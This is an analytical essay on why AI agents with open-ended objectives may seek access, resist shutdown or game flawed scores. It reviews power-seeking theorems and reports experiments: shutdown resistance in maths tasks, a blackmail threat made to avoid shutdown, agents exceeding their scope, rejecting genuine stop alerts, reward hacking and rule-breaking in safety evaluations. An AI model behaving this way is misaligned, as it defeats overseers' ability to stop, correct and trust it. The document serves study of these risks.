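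Growth has since been faster. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* puts the time horizon of GPT-5, from August 2025, at around 2 hours and 17 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months later. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by November 2026 the best models could complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that task length was doubling every 3.6 months.

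The trend is more reliable than the individual figures. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and METR had to estimate most of the human completion times in its newest set of tasks. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that uncertainty about human times changed the doubling time by less than 10% but could plausibly shift the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. According to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026), the tenfold increase from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is also much easier for AI than the next one, from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

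METR's "time horizon" measures the difficulty of tasks, which agents usually finish several times faster than people do. It has little to do with how long an objective lasts. One task, quoted by the newsletter Understanding AI, is to write custom graphics-chip code for trade-execution software while preserving everything the software does. A human programmer would finish that in about eight hours, whereas a much easier job, such as watching a server for faults, could go on for years.

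The tasks agents can complete are also shorter in ordinary work than in METR's tests. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of the company's research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculated that METR-based estimates of the task length at which agents succeed 80% of the time were 33 times what OpenAI found internally and 41 times what Google found. Naam inferred the METR figures from the models' scores on another index, so the exact multiples are uncertain, but a large gap is consistent with the 46% completion rate at OpenAI.

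Scope has widened more clearly than the other four dimensions. Agents that handled single pieces of code in early 2025 now take on whole research tasks, and METR has added open-ended tasks to its tests. One task was to design an evaluation that METR could use, and Faisal reports that its staff judged none of the models' designs good enough. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee. People are therefore delegating broader work before the models do it well.

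Agents also have more means available, since they can now operate a computer much as a person would. They don't always stay within the means people permit. OpenAI tested whether models would exceed their authorised scope when a task was difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time, whereas GPT-6 Astra never did. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that in METR's tests, on tasks longer than eight hours, a review found at least 16% of the runs counted as successes to be illegitimate.

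The evidence on horizon is weaker. Agents can work for longer without help, as GPT-6.2 Astra did in its 15-hour attacks on a simulated network, but success at such a task still depends only on what happens before it ends.

There are no comparable measurements of whether people now give agents more objectives that can never be fully satisfied, or demand more certainty from them. METR's original tasks all have clear criteria for success, so each has an end. In OpenAI's figures, the closest task to a continuing duty is checking on training runs, which agents did successfully 79% of the time, but training runs also end. An objective like "Keep the company secure" would be hard to turn into a benchmark because the grader would have to choose an arbitrary day to end the test.

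## Why open-ended objectives reward resources, access and continued operation

The security agent's job never ends, so lasting access, computing power and money would all be useful to it. Some researchers make the much broader claim that almost any goal gives an agent reasons to want these same things.

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) gave the instrumental convergence thesis its usual name and wording. According to the thesis, certain things would raise an agent's chances of success "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He listed survival, keeping one's present goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources.

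Bostrom's argument for why an agent would try to survive is much the same as Omohundro's for the chess robot, but he limits it to agents whose goals extend some way into the future. It doesn't apply to an agent that only wants something to happen in the next ten seconds. Bostrom also noted that software can copy itself, so an agent may not need any particular copy to survive. A technician who stopped one copy of the security agent would barely slow its work if another copy kept running elsewhere.

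Omohundro called these tendencies "drives", a word Bostrom thought misleading because it suggests an urge. People fill out their tax returns without any urge to do so, because the trouble caused by not filing would get in the way of many other things they want. Similarly, an agent could resist a shutdown because it would get in the way of the agent's objective.

### Counting the goals that favour survival

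*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves a formal version of part of this idea. Its agent acts in a Markov decision process, a simplified world with a finite set of states, a set of actions, and a rule for where each action leads from each state. A reward function assigns a number to every state. A policy specifies an action for every state, and an optimal policy earns the most total reward, with later rewards discounted by γ.

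In the paper's main example, the agent begins at a junction where it can shut down permanently or enter one of two regions, each with two states. In the right region, the agent can settle in either state. In the left region, it can settle in only one and has to keep leaving and returning to collect reward from the other.

Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. To measure the power of a state s, they work out how well an agent starting there could do under each possible reward function, then take the average:

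POWER(s) = (1−γ)/γ × average of [V*(s) − R(s)].

V*(s) is the largest total reward the agent can get starting from s. R(s) is the reward for already being in s, which the formula subtracts because the agent can't control it. The factor in front converts the total into an average per step, since the total would otherwise grow without limit as γ approached 1.

Suppose the reward of each state is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent that has shut down gets the same reward forever, which averages 1/2. An agent in the right-hand region can pick the better of two states, which averages 2/3. With n states to pick from, the best averages n/(n+1), so the best of three averages 0.75 and the best of nine averages 0.9. Each extra option always helps in this model, but by less than the one before, and a tenth adds only about 0.009.

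An average over many goals doesn't show what an agent with one particular goal will do, so the theorem relies on a symmetry between reward functions. If a reward function makes shutdown the best choice, swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for another state where the agent could settle makes that other state the best choice. Every reward function that favours shutdown therefore has a partner that favours staying on, or several partners if there are several states to swap with.

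*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) illustrates this with the video game Pac-Man. Suppose the game can end in three ways: a ghost kills Pac-Man, he reaches a cherry, or he reaches an apple. There are six ways to assign the values 10, 5 and 0 to those endings.

| Death | Cherry | Apple | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Die |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Die |
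| 5 | 10 | 0 | Survive |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Survive |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Survive |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Survive |

In four of the six reward assignments, Pac-Man does best by surviving, although none of those four gives him points for being alive. He has to survive to reach either the cherry or the apple.

The theorem has two versions. The strict version holds for every discount factor, but only if the futures that follow one action include a relabelled copy of all the futures that follow the other. Real environments rarely meet this condition. The more widely applicable version covers agents that optimize only their average reward over an unlimited future (γ = 1). Turner and colleagues conclude that such agents tend to avoid shutdown, and that a misbehaving one would generally stop people from deactivating it if it physically could.

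This conclusion depends on strong assumptions. The agent acts optimally, which even superhuman systems rarely do in complicated environments, and it can see the whole state of its world. "Most reward functions" means most ways of shuffling the rewards, each counted once, but designers don't choose rewards that way. Turner and colleagues acknowledge all of this. They only conjecture, extrapolating from their results, that optimal agents with γ close to 1 tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. They also describe one environment in which seeking power is a detour for most reward functions.

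### How much the horizon matters

A small calculation shows how strongly the result depends on γ. Suppose an agent can shut down now for a reward r, or stay on and take one of n other rewards a step later. All the rewards are independent random numbers between 0 and 1.

The agent will take the largest of the later rewards, M, if it stays on. One step of delay makes M worth γM, so the agent shuts down if r is greater than γM. For any given M, the chance of that is 1 − γM. Since M averages n/(n+1), the overall probability that shutdown is best is

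1 − γn/(n+1).

| Later rewards to choose from | γ = 1 | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.325 | 0.625 | 0.925 |
| 9 | 0.1 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.91 |
| 99 | 0.01 | 0.109 | 0.505 | 0.901 |

With no discounting and three later rewards, only a quarter of the randomly drawn goals favour shutdown. That share rises to 62.5% at γ = 0.5, an effective horizon of two steps, and to 92.5% at γ = 0.1. However many later options the agent has, the share at γ = 0.5 never falls below one half, because even a guaranteed perfect reward one step later is worth only half as much as a perfect reward now.

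Even an agent with a long horizon can prefer to shut down if the later rewards are far enough away. If they are 100 steps away instead of one, γ¹⁰⁰ replaces γ in the formula. With three later rewards, an agent with γ = 0.99, which has a horizon of about 100 steps, would then shut down for about 73% of goals, compared with about 32% at γ = 0.999.

These figures are shares of hypothetical goals, so they don't predict how real agents will behave. They also depend on shutdown yielding its reward sooner than the alternatives. The Pac-Man example has no discounting, so all endings count equally whenever they come. But an agent on a company network is closer to the case where the alternatives take longer, because a technician could switch it off today, while most of what it could do with its access would yield rewards over the following months.

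### From optimal agents to trained ones

Turner and Tadepalli removed the assumption that the agent acts optimally. Their proof instead requires the agent to be retargetable, meaning that changing some setting in its decision-making, such as its reward function, can redirect it from one outcome to others. If every setting that leads to shutdown has n distinct counterparts that lead to staying on, then the settings that lead to staying on outnumber those that lead to shutdown by at least n to 1.

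Even very unintelligent procedures can be retargetable. In one of Turner and Tadepalli's examples, a procedure takes a number from 1 to 6 as its setting and sends Pac-Man to the ghost only if the number is 1. A procedure that always chooses the ghost isn't retargetable, because no setting changes its choice. Turner and Tadepalli suspect that more useful learning methods will be more retargetable, because people want to point the same system at many different tasks. That is plausible, but people might be able to point an agent at many tasks and still have no way to make it stop when told to.

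In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) ask what happens once training has ruled out some goals. They consider every reward function under which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal. In the video game CoinRun, for example, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so an agent that learned to reach the end did just as well as one that learned to reach the coin.

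Now suppose the trained agent enters an unfamiliar situation in which it can shut down. If a goal fits its training and favours shutdown, we can swap the goal's reward for shutdown with its reward for a state that the agent could keep returning to. The altered goal fits the training just as well, because training involved neither state, but it favours staying on to collect the larger reward repeatedly. With n such states, at least n/(n+1) of the goals that fit the training lead the agent to avoid shutdown. That is 75% for n = 3 and 99% for n = 99.

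The proof assumes that the agent is equally likely to learn any of these goals. It also assumes a high discount factor, a new situation from which the agent can't return to any familiar state, and no negative rewards. If rewards could be negative, an agent might prefer shutdown because it would end the penalties.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, rejects the idea that all the compatible goals are equally likely. Someone who comes across an unattended albino snake for the first time will probably not steal it, because they have already learned that stealing is wrong and can apply that lesson here. The number of other things they could do with the snake hardly affects the odds. Language models also learn general features of situations, so one that wouldn't steal a garden snake probably wouldn't steal an albino one.

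In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher Thorstad gives another argument against counting goals. Suppose designers replace the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can never leave and where it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. Perhaps agents really would go, in which case the danger is easy to fix. More likely, a sophisticated agent would see little difference between counting sheep forever and shutting down, and then the number of states in each option would be little help in predicting what it will do.

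This seems right, so the 75% and 99% figures don't give the chance that a real agent will resist shutdown. The theorems are more useful for showing that an agent can have a reason to avoid shutdown without a survival instinct or any hostility. How often trained agents have such a reason depends on what training teaches them.

### Useful to have and worth pursuing

Even if power would help an agent achieve its goal, other things it values may keep it from pursuing power. Thorstad develops that objection by separating three claims that people often run together:

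- **Goal Realization:** certain things would raise the chances of achieving a wide range of goals.
- **Goal Pursuit:** a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
- **Catastrophic Goal Pursuit:** they would pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose its power.

Bostrom's thesis goes from the claim that things like resources would help agents achieve a wide range of goals (Goal Realization) to the claim that many agents are likely to pursue them (Goal Pursuit). Thorstad thinks that step needs a separate argument. Getting from there to catastrophe takes another argument, since most people like being paid but very few want to rule the world. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about countries. A state that seeks power won't necessarily destroy all its rivals, because it may care at least a little about the people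 who live there.

Thorstad's distinction weakens arguments about human extinction more than it weakens the case of the security agent. To defeat its overseers, that agent only has to pursue access or continued operation somewhat further than they want, for example by hiding a spare login so that it can finish the job. But the usefulness of access and continued operation doesn't establish that the agent would pursue them, since regard for its owners' wishes could stop it from doing so.

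Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, tests the same step with decision theory. He imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires are chosen at random from all possible desires, and asks which acts she is more likely to choose than chance alone would suggest. He finds that Sia leans towards choices that leave less to luck, preserve her present desires, or give her more choices later. He finds no such bias towards survival, self-improvement, new technology or resources.

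Part of the reason is that an agent usually has to give something up to get something useful. Being a billionaire would make it easier for Gallow to pursue his aims, but he is unlikely to try to become one because he values the time it would take more than the money. Or suppose Sia only wants to bring you a quart of milk from the shop as soon as possible. Stopping to hoard resources would delay the milk.

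The milk errand is a bounded objective, and a good example of why such objectives are safer. If Sia's job were instead to keep your refrigerator stocked for the next ten years, some preparation would pay for itself. Gallow's result is also about an agent whose desires are a complete mystery. People know more than that about the security agent, because they gave it a continuing job and probably trained it to do such jobs well. (Gallow himself thinks it fair to suspect that training for a task makes a desire to perform that task more likely, though he sets the point aside.)

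Skill also reduces some of the downsides of seeking extra access. An expert hacker can get it faster than a novice, and with less risk of failure. Gallow warns against assuming that downsides shrink as intelligence rises, because what counts as a downside depends on the agent's desires. That warning partly applies here, since hacking skill reduces the time and risk involved but not any reluctance that comes from caring about the rules.

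Christian Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* is more favorable to the thesis that power is a convergent goal. He concludes that the thesis contains "at least an element of truth" but may not help much with prediction, because one often can't tell which option gives an agent the most power without knowing what it ultimately wants. For example, a large bank balance might be more useful to one agent and the password to a laboratory more useful to another. The thesis is more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power.

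The security agent is nowhere near absolute power over the world, but permissions on computer networks are often nested, so that an administrator can do everything an ordinary user can and much more. On such a network, even someone who knows nothing about an agent's goals can tell fairly easily which of two accounts gives it more power. Tarsney's reason for doubting predictions is therefore weaker for computer access than for most other kinds of power.

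### Goals that take time to achieve

A simpler argument for survival doesn't involve counting goals. In *The Veto Variable*, Clark (2026) replies to Gallow that if a goal requires an agent to keep operating for some length of time, switching the agent off before that time is up makes success less likely. This follows from the goal itself, so it doesn't depend on how anyone distributes probabilities over other goals the agent might have had.

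The argument also applies to bounded objectives, but only until the work is complete. An agent with an hour's work to do has a reason to keep running for that hour, while the security agent always has a reason to keep running.

Clark's claim holds only if the agent is confident about both its goal and its own competence. If it thought it might have misunderstood its instructions, it could regard a shutdown as a useful correction. Its goal must also not depend on the welfare of the people who can shut it down. Clark concedes that knowing the direction of an incentive without its size is not enough to predict what an agent will do. It might respond by resisting its overseers, complying with their requests, or making itself so useful that nobody wants to switch it off.

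Thorstad summarises a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley which suggests that even a slight preference for staying on could matter. Thornley's agent can leave a shutdown button alone, press it, or make it less likely that anyone will press it. Suppose the agent has consistent preferences, plans ahead, and cares about interfering with the button only because of what follows. If it prefers what it expects to happen with the button unpressed, it will reliably interfere to make a press less likely. The strength of the preference makes no difference, because interfering has no drawback for the agent in this model. That assumption is unrealistic for most agents, but less so for one that is far better at breaking into systems than the button's builders were at protecting it.

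Thorstad replies that a request can change what an agent prefers. His dog would rather eat the disgusting thing it has just found, but drops it when he asks. A request is evidence that something may be going wrong, and an agent that respects people's wishes may also prefer to do as they ask. Thornley's theorem describes an agent to which nobody has said anything. Once someone has asked the agent to stop, whether it resists depends on how much it cares about the request. Thorstad thinks agents would have to be remarkably indifferent to cause a catastrophe after an emphatic warning. A security agent could be much less indifferent than that and still keep a company's network running against a technician's wishes.

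Philosophers also disagree about whether an agent has a reason to protect its goals from change. Bostrom thought so, since an agent is more likely to achieve its present goal if it still has that goal tomorrow, and Gallow's calculation supports him. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025) argues that rationality doesn't require an agent to protect its goals. A rational agent has to take the means to the goals it has, so if it gives up a goal, it no longer has to take the means to that goal. Even if this is correct, actual agents needn't be perfectly rational, so they might still resist retraining.

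Heylighen (2026) objects more broadly in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that living things evolved to keep themselves alive, whereas a language model gets its goals from users' prompts and has no drive of its own towards survival or dominance. He adds that the real world has too many possibilities for any computer to evaluate, so no machine could work out what would maximise a realistic goal. Both points may be true, but the problem remains. A user's prompt can describe a job that never ends, and an agent doesn't need to evaluate every possible future to notice that a certain script will switch it off before it finishes.

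### What models do when someone tries to stop them

The best-known evidence comes from experiments at Palisade Research in 2025, in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a list of maths problems and a command to run for each new problem. Partway through, the model was told that running the command again would start a script to shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered further problems. According to Thorstad, the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

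Those figures come from runs where the researchers told the models to complete the problems but didn't tell them to allow the shutdown. Adding an instruction to allow it reduced resistance to 2% in o3 and eliminated it in GPT-5, but Grok 4 still resisted 72% of the time. When the researchers said the shutdown should go ahead even if it interrupted the task, Grok 4's rate was 67%. It fell to 2% only after they said that the shutdown took priority over "literally any other instruction".

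A team at Google DeepMind suspected that the instructions were still unclear, and changed them for three leading models. The resistance disappeared when the team told the models exactly how to allow the shutdown, by continuing to ask for the next task. It also disappeared when the team instead explained that a more capable system would replace the models and they would be wiped out. A model that valued its own survival should have resisted more after hearing that, so the result is strong evidence against self-preservation as the explanation.

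It counts less against the reason Omohundro described, which is that an agent stays on to finish its task. The models had a list of problems to complete and an ambiguous warning about a script, and many prioritized the problems. Clearer wording fixed this. But operators who need to stop an agent quickly may not word the request carefully, and clear wording would not help with an agent that understood the request but had a goal that outweighed it.

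Thorstad points out that stopping the maths task late would have harmed nobody, that one of the 13 models accounted for most of the persistent resistance, and that no one should generalise far from a single task. The same caution applies to a 2025 experiment in which Anthropic's Claude 4 read fictional emails showing that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. The model threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. This shows a model using personal information to protect itself, but in a scenario designed to give it the opportunity.

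Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026), in *SysAdmin*, tried to find out how often models seek power when nothing in particular provokes them. They put seven models in charge of a sealed-off Linux computer. In each run, a model had ten administrative tasks to do in sequence, with up to 25 turns for each. The researchers chose tasks that the model could complete without extra power, although extra power might seem helpful. For instance, a model setting up secure remote access could also quietly add its own key to get back in later.

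Each model completed ten runs in each of four conditions, for 2,800 tasks in all. Some conditions included a threat to terminate the model if it passed fewer than 70% of its tests, some included a warning that people would check for shortcuts, and one included both. Another AI model read the records and flagged 51 tasks for power-seeking. Human reviewers agreed with 40 of those flags and found no missed cases in the sample of other tasks they read.

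| Model | Corrected rate of power-seeking | Score for resisting a change of goal (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.03% | 0.71 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.78% | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.56% | 0.03 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.28% | 0.03 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.54% | 0.34 |
| Grok 4 | 0.78% | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0 |

These rates are low, and some of the power-seeking was probably confusion. Gemini 2.5 Pro could see the names of upcoming tasks and sometimes started them without waiting for instructions. The threat of termination didn't increase power-seeking overall. Before the correction, the average rate was 1% with the threat alone and 2% with neither the threat nor the warning. To check that their method could detect power-seeking, the researchers ran 40 tests in which they told a model to seek power. The method flagged all 40.

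Claude Opus 4.6 responded to the threat fairly innocently. When its pass rate dropped below 70%, it often tried to repair tasks it had failed earlier, and it openly said it was doing so to avoid termination. It never tried to gain more autonomy or hide what it was doing.

The right-hand column of the table is more worrying for anyone who needs to stop an agent. Azarm and colleagues sometimes interrupted a model with a security alert that told it to abandon its task and included a code from its original instructions. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 60 to 70% of the alerts, reasoning that an attacker must have stolen the code. GPT-5.2 refused in about 40% of runs and asked for a signed message, although no system for signing messages existed. Grok 4 took the alerts for attempts to trick it into ignoring its safety rules, and did so twice as often when threatened with termination. The researchers counted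 these refusals separately from the power-seeking rates.

A company would often want the security agent to refuse an order that might be fake, because otherwise an attacker could disable the agent just by sending it a message. The refusals therefore look more like poor judgement about whom to obey than attempts to survive. Either way, a technician with a genuine reason to stop the agent would be unable to do so. A cut-off that doesn't need the agent's agreement would avoid the problem, provided the agent can't get around it.

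The study has other limits. The AI judge was lenient about unnecessary use of administrator rights, which is common among human administrators, and none of the seven models is among the strongest available in December 2026. The tasks were also much shorter than a continuing duty. Models sought power in 8.7% of cases when they used 16 to 20 turns on a task, compared with 1.0% when they finished within five. Longer work may give a model more reason or opportunity to overstep, but difficult tasks also take more turns and produce more confusion. Azarm and colleagues suggest running tests that last for days or weeks, in which small gains in control could build on one another.

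## Why broad objectives are hard to specify

An agent's reasons to keep its access and stay running would do little harm if its objective included everything people care about. The instruction "Keep the company secure" leaves out nearly all of that. The directors could instead give the agent a measurable target, such as reducing the number of intrusions recorded each month, but a precise target can go wrong in ways that a vague one doesn't.

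### Goodhart's law

This problem is known as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. Its usual wording is "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

A measure is useful because it tracks what people want across the actions they ordinarily take. For example, when a security team repairs a faulty server or blocks a suspicious address, real and recorded intrusions both fall. But nobody checked the measure against every possible action. Switching off the log reduces recorded intrusions to zero while making the company less safe. Counting recorded intrusions works well as long as the log stays on, but an agent searching for the lowest possible count has a strong reason to switch it off.

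Suppose one in 10,000 of an agent's possible actions exploits a flaw in the measure, and that any such action scores higher than every action that doesn't. An agent that considers 10 random actions and takes the best-scoring one has a 0.1% chance of choosing an exploit. The chance is about 10% if it considers 1,000 actions, 63% if it considers 10,000, and over 99.99% if it considers 100,000. The flaw is the same in each case, but an agent that considers more actions is more likely to exploit it.

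Skill also gives an agent more actions to choose from. A well-protected log is a fair measure of a novice's work because the novice can't alter it, but a more skilled agent might be able to. This is especially a problem with hacking because the measure is usually software, so an agent that gets better at hacking also gets better at attacking its own score. A chess engine doesn't have this problem because the rules define checkmate completely and no legal move can produce a false win.

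The same mechanism causes reward hacking, as when language models edited the files of a chess game they were losing. The term comes from reinforcement learning. The US standards agency NIST explains that developers in that field have to design training tasks carefully so that models don't settle on unintended solutions that earn a high reward. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* gives two examples from simple systems. An agent lost reward for every unwatered tomato it could see, so it put a bucket over its head. Another was supposed to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one, but its reward depended on the height of the top of the red brick, so it stood the red brick on end and let go.

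### Leaving something out

A score can accurately measure everything it covers and still cause harm because of what it omits. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses a case in which a person cares about several goods but a robot's score counts only some of them. The person always prefers more of each good, but the goods compete for limited resources, and no good can fall below its minimum level.

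Their first theorem is that if the robot's changes to the world settle down to a final state, every good missing from the score ends up at its minimum. If a missing good were still above its minimum, the robot could raise its score by removing a little more of that good and using the freed resources to increase a good that counts, so the world would not yet be in its final state.

Suppose a company divides nine units of effort among protection from intruders, reliable servers and convenience for staff. The true value to the company is the sum of the square roots of the three amounts, so each extra unit of effort on any one of them adds less than the one before. The agent's score counts only protection and reliability.

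| Protection | Reliability | Convenience | Score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 3.46 | 5.20 |
| 3.5 | 3.5 | 2 | 3.74 | 5.16 |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 4.00 | 5.00 |
| 4.5 | 4.5 | 0 | 4.24 | 4.24 |

The score rises by about a quarter of a point at every step, so directors who watched only the score would see steady progress. True value falls by only 0.04 at the first step and 0.16 at the second, but by 0.76 at the last. An agent that isn't good enough to get past the second row does almost no damage, while a more skilled one reaches the last row and does much more.

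True value can even rise at first. If the company had started with one unit each of protection and reliability and seven of convenience, its true value would have been 4.65. The same agent would first have raised that to 5.20, then lowered it to 4.24. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found this pattern in their own example, a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but the score counts only the first two. Total value rises, levels off, and then falls below its starting point. The same thing eventually happens whichever two of the four the score counts.

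The company's loss is limited because convenience can't fall below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove a stronger theorem, in which optimising the score eventually pushes true value below any given level. This theorem further requires that changing the world far enough in any direction is either impossible or bad for the person, and that at least one omitted good can fall far enough.

The amount of some goods can fall far below zero, as when savings turn into debt. Suppose an amount x of each good has value −e^(−x), where x can be negative, so that each unit lost lowers value by about 2.7 times as much as the one before. Moving from (3, 3, 3) to (9.5, 9.5, −10) uses the same budget of nine. It raises a score that counts only the first two goods by less than 0.1, but lowers the true value of all three by about 22,000.

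The harm an incomplete objective can cause depends on what it omits. If a security agent's objective omits staff's ability to log in, the worst outcome for access is that nobody can log in, but a hospital's security agent whose objective omits patients' safety could do far more harm.

Both theorems also assume that the score never changes and that the robot pushes it as high as possible. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that relaxing these assumptions helps a lot. If the robot leaves every good the score omits unchanged, any gain in a suitable score is a real gain. People can also make steady progress by regularly revising the score to count whatever matters most to them, provided the robot doesn't waste resources or change the world faster than they can react. This works only if the robot lets them revise the score, and an agent whose job never ends may have a reason to stop them.

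### From a flawed objective to loss of control

In *Take Goodhart Seriously* (October 2025), Maier, Maier and David argue that errors of this kind in general-purpose AI will lead to loss of control if developers keep optimising without limit. They begin with two sources of error. A trained model never fully achieves its training objective, because its size, data and computing power are finite. The objective also only approximates what the developers want, because nobody can write down human preferences as a complete formula.

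Both claims are true, but neither shows that the errors are large. Every contract leaves something out, yet most work well enough. One kind of training error, falling short of the best possible score, may even help, because the model hasn't reached the extremes where the score is least reliable. Maier and colleagues themselves suggest stopping training early as a safeguard.

The argument depends much more on what happens to these errors under strong optimisation. Maier and colleagues use recent mathematical results that treat the score as true value plus an error. The options with the highest scores are mostly very good ones if true value has the thicker tail, meaning that it is more likely than the error to take extreme values. If the error has the thicker tail, they are mostly options that the score badly overrates.

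An agent's choices can improve even as the error in their scores grows. Suppose true value and error are independent and follow the same bell curve, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If an agent picks the highest-scoring of 10 options, its choice has an average score of about 2.2 and an average true value of about 1.1. With a million options, the averages rise to about 6.9 and 3.4. The gap between score and true value roughly triples, but so does the true value. If the error instead had a much thicker tail, the winning option would usually score highest because of an extreme error, and its true value would be close to average however long the agent searched. Further search would leave people worse off if the largest errors came with harm, as they do when an agent switches off the log.

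Maier and colleagues call this harmful case a "plausible default" for general-purpose AI, because human preferences have many dimensions that a score leaves unconstrained. They also say that nobody can determine in advance which case applies. This uncertainty is a good reason for caution, but it doesn't make the harmful case likely. The mathematical results cover only certain families of probability distributions, and they describe what happens as optimisation becomes extremely strong, which may be well beyond the point where a system is useful. Developers can also notice that something has gone wrong without having a formula for everything they want, for example when staff complain that they can't log in.

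The final step is that a capable agent pursuing the wrong goal would resist correction, since restrictions get in the way of a high score. This relies on instrumental convergence, so it is open to Thorstad's objection that an agent may have a use for power and still not pursue it. Maier and colleagues reply that developers can't reliably train such behaviour away, because they can neither specify it fully nor guarantee that training will work. But training may still work without a guarantee. Several leading models resisted shutdown in an ambiguous test but stopped resisting once researchers worded the instructions clearly.

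The paper therefore makes a good case that strongly optimising an imperfect objective is risky, but a weaker case that this ends in loss of control. Its account of flawed scores does not depend on general capability, so it applies equally to an agent that is expert only at hacking.

### Curing cancer as quickly as possible

In 2019, the computer scientist Stuart Russell gave a hypothetical example of an incomplete objective. People ask a superintelligent system to find a cure for cancer as quickly as possible, because somebody dies of the disease every 3.5 seconds. Within hours, the system has read all the biomedical literature and proposed millions of untested compounds. Within weeks, it has given every living person several tumours, because that is the fastest way to run the trials. The instruction specifies a cure and speed but omits consent and the health of the people in the trials.

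Thorstad replies in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that this would be a serious danger if engineers had to write goals into machines as simple formulas, but that people can now instruct language models, which know a great deal about what people mean. He cites the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, who argued in 2023 that these models' moral understanding makes them much less prone to exploit a badly specified goal. Thorstad tried Russell's example on GPT-4o, which was far from the best model available. He told it to imagine that it was superintelligent and that its only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and it listed sensible strategies. When he asked whether it would consider infecting everyone with tumours, it refused, saying that its purpose would be to save lives without creating unnecessary harm.

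This is a good reply to the example as Russell tells it. A system that has read the whole medical literature must have learned that people don't want tumours. Language models also fill in most of what ordinary instructions leave out, so people can give them a job in one sentence.

However, Thorstad's test was easy in one important respect. He described the harmful plan himself and asked the model for its opinion. An agent in the middle of a long job has to notice without help that its next step is harmful, at a moment when that step would help it finish. The test also measured only what the model said. Developers still train models with scores, such as the number of software tests their code passes, and a model could understand an instruction perfectly while having learned to do whatever scores well. (How training produces such goals is a separate matter.)

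Cybersecurity tests provide some evidence about what models do when they know the rules. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published results for five models from OpenAI and Anthropic. It counted a model as cheating if it went outside the task's scope or did something the rules explicitly prohibited. Nobody had prompted the models to cheat. According to a Chinese-language account, *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), the rates ranged from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, which tried to cheat in 67 of 475 runs. AISI treats these figures as lower bounds because its automated monitor may have missed some cases.

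Some models broke rules they had clearly understood. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about prohibited actions but carried them out anyway, while Claude Mythos Preview recognised the rules but made exceptions for itself. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* adds that when researchers asked afterwards, the models described their actions as wrong less than half the time. In one case, a configuration error had made the task impossible, but the model kept looking for a solution and ran code that contacted internet services outside the institute. This set off a security alert but caused no damage.

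A model can therefore understand an instruction and still not act on it. Understanding does seem to rule out the grotesque misreadings in Russell's example, since nothing in these tests resembles giving people tumours to save time. But models can still break smaller rules that prevent them from finishing a task. This is less frightening, but it would be enough for the security agent to keep a login it was supposed to give up.

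### How often agents cheat

Cheating is hard to count because researchers usually rely on people or other AI models to spot it, and both make mistakes, as *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) points out. Efroni's solution is to plant automatically detectable exploits in the tasks. The broadest recent comparison of models is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. It covers 20 models and measures the share of runs in which agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios.

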